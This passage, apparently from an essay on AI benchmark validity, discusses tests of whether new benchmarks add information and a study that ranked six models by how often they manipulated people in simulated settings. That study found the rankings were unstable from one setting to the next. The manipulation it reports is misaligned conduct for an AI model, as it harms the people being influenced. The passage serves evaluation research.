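Zhu's results show why he wants both tests. The four work benchmarks failed the first because they formed no group of their own, and passed the second only narrowly. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the differences between models on the work benchmarks, and three underlying scores explained 81%. The three scores predicted better than the average with the simple methods that worked best, but worse with more flexible ones. The improvement was just as large for the eight other benchmarks, so it is evidence that leaderboards need more than one number, not that tests of paid work are special. Zhu notes that the second test cannot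 judge a benchmark for an ability that no other benchmark covers, because there is nothing to predict it from.

The results on bAbI and ReCoRD show that disagreeing with older benchmarks is not enough to make a new one worth having. More recently, in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how often they manipulated people in six simulated settings. The rankings were almost unrelated from one setting to the next, with an average correlation of 0.055. Models may have no stable tendency to manipulate, as the researchers concluded, or six models may be too few and the measurements too noisy to reveal one. Dataset makers can distinguish between these explanations by splitting their questions into two random halves and ranking the models on each. If the halves disagree with each other as much as they do with the older benchmarks, the new ranking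 is mostly noise.
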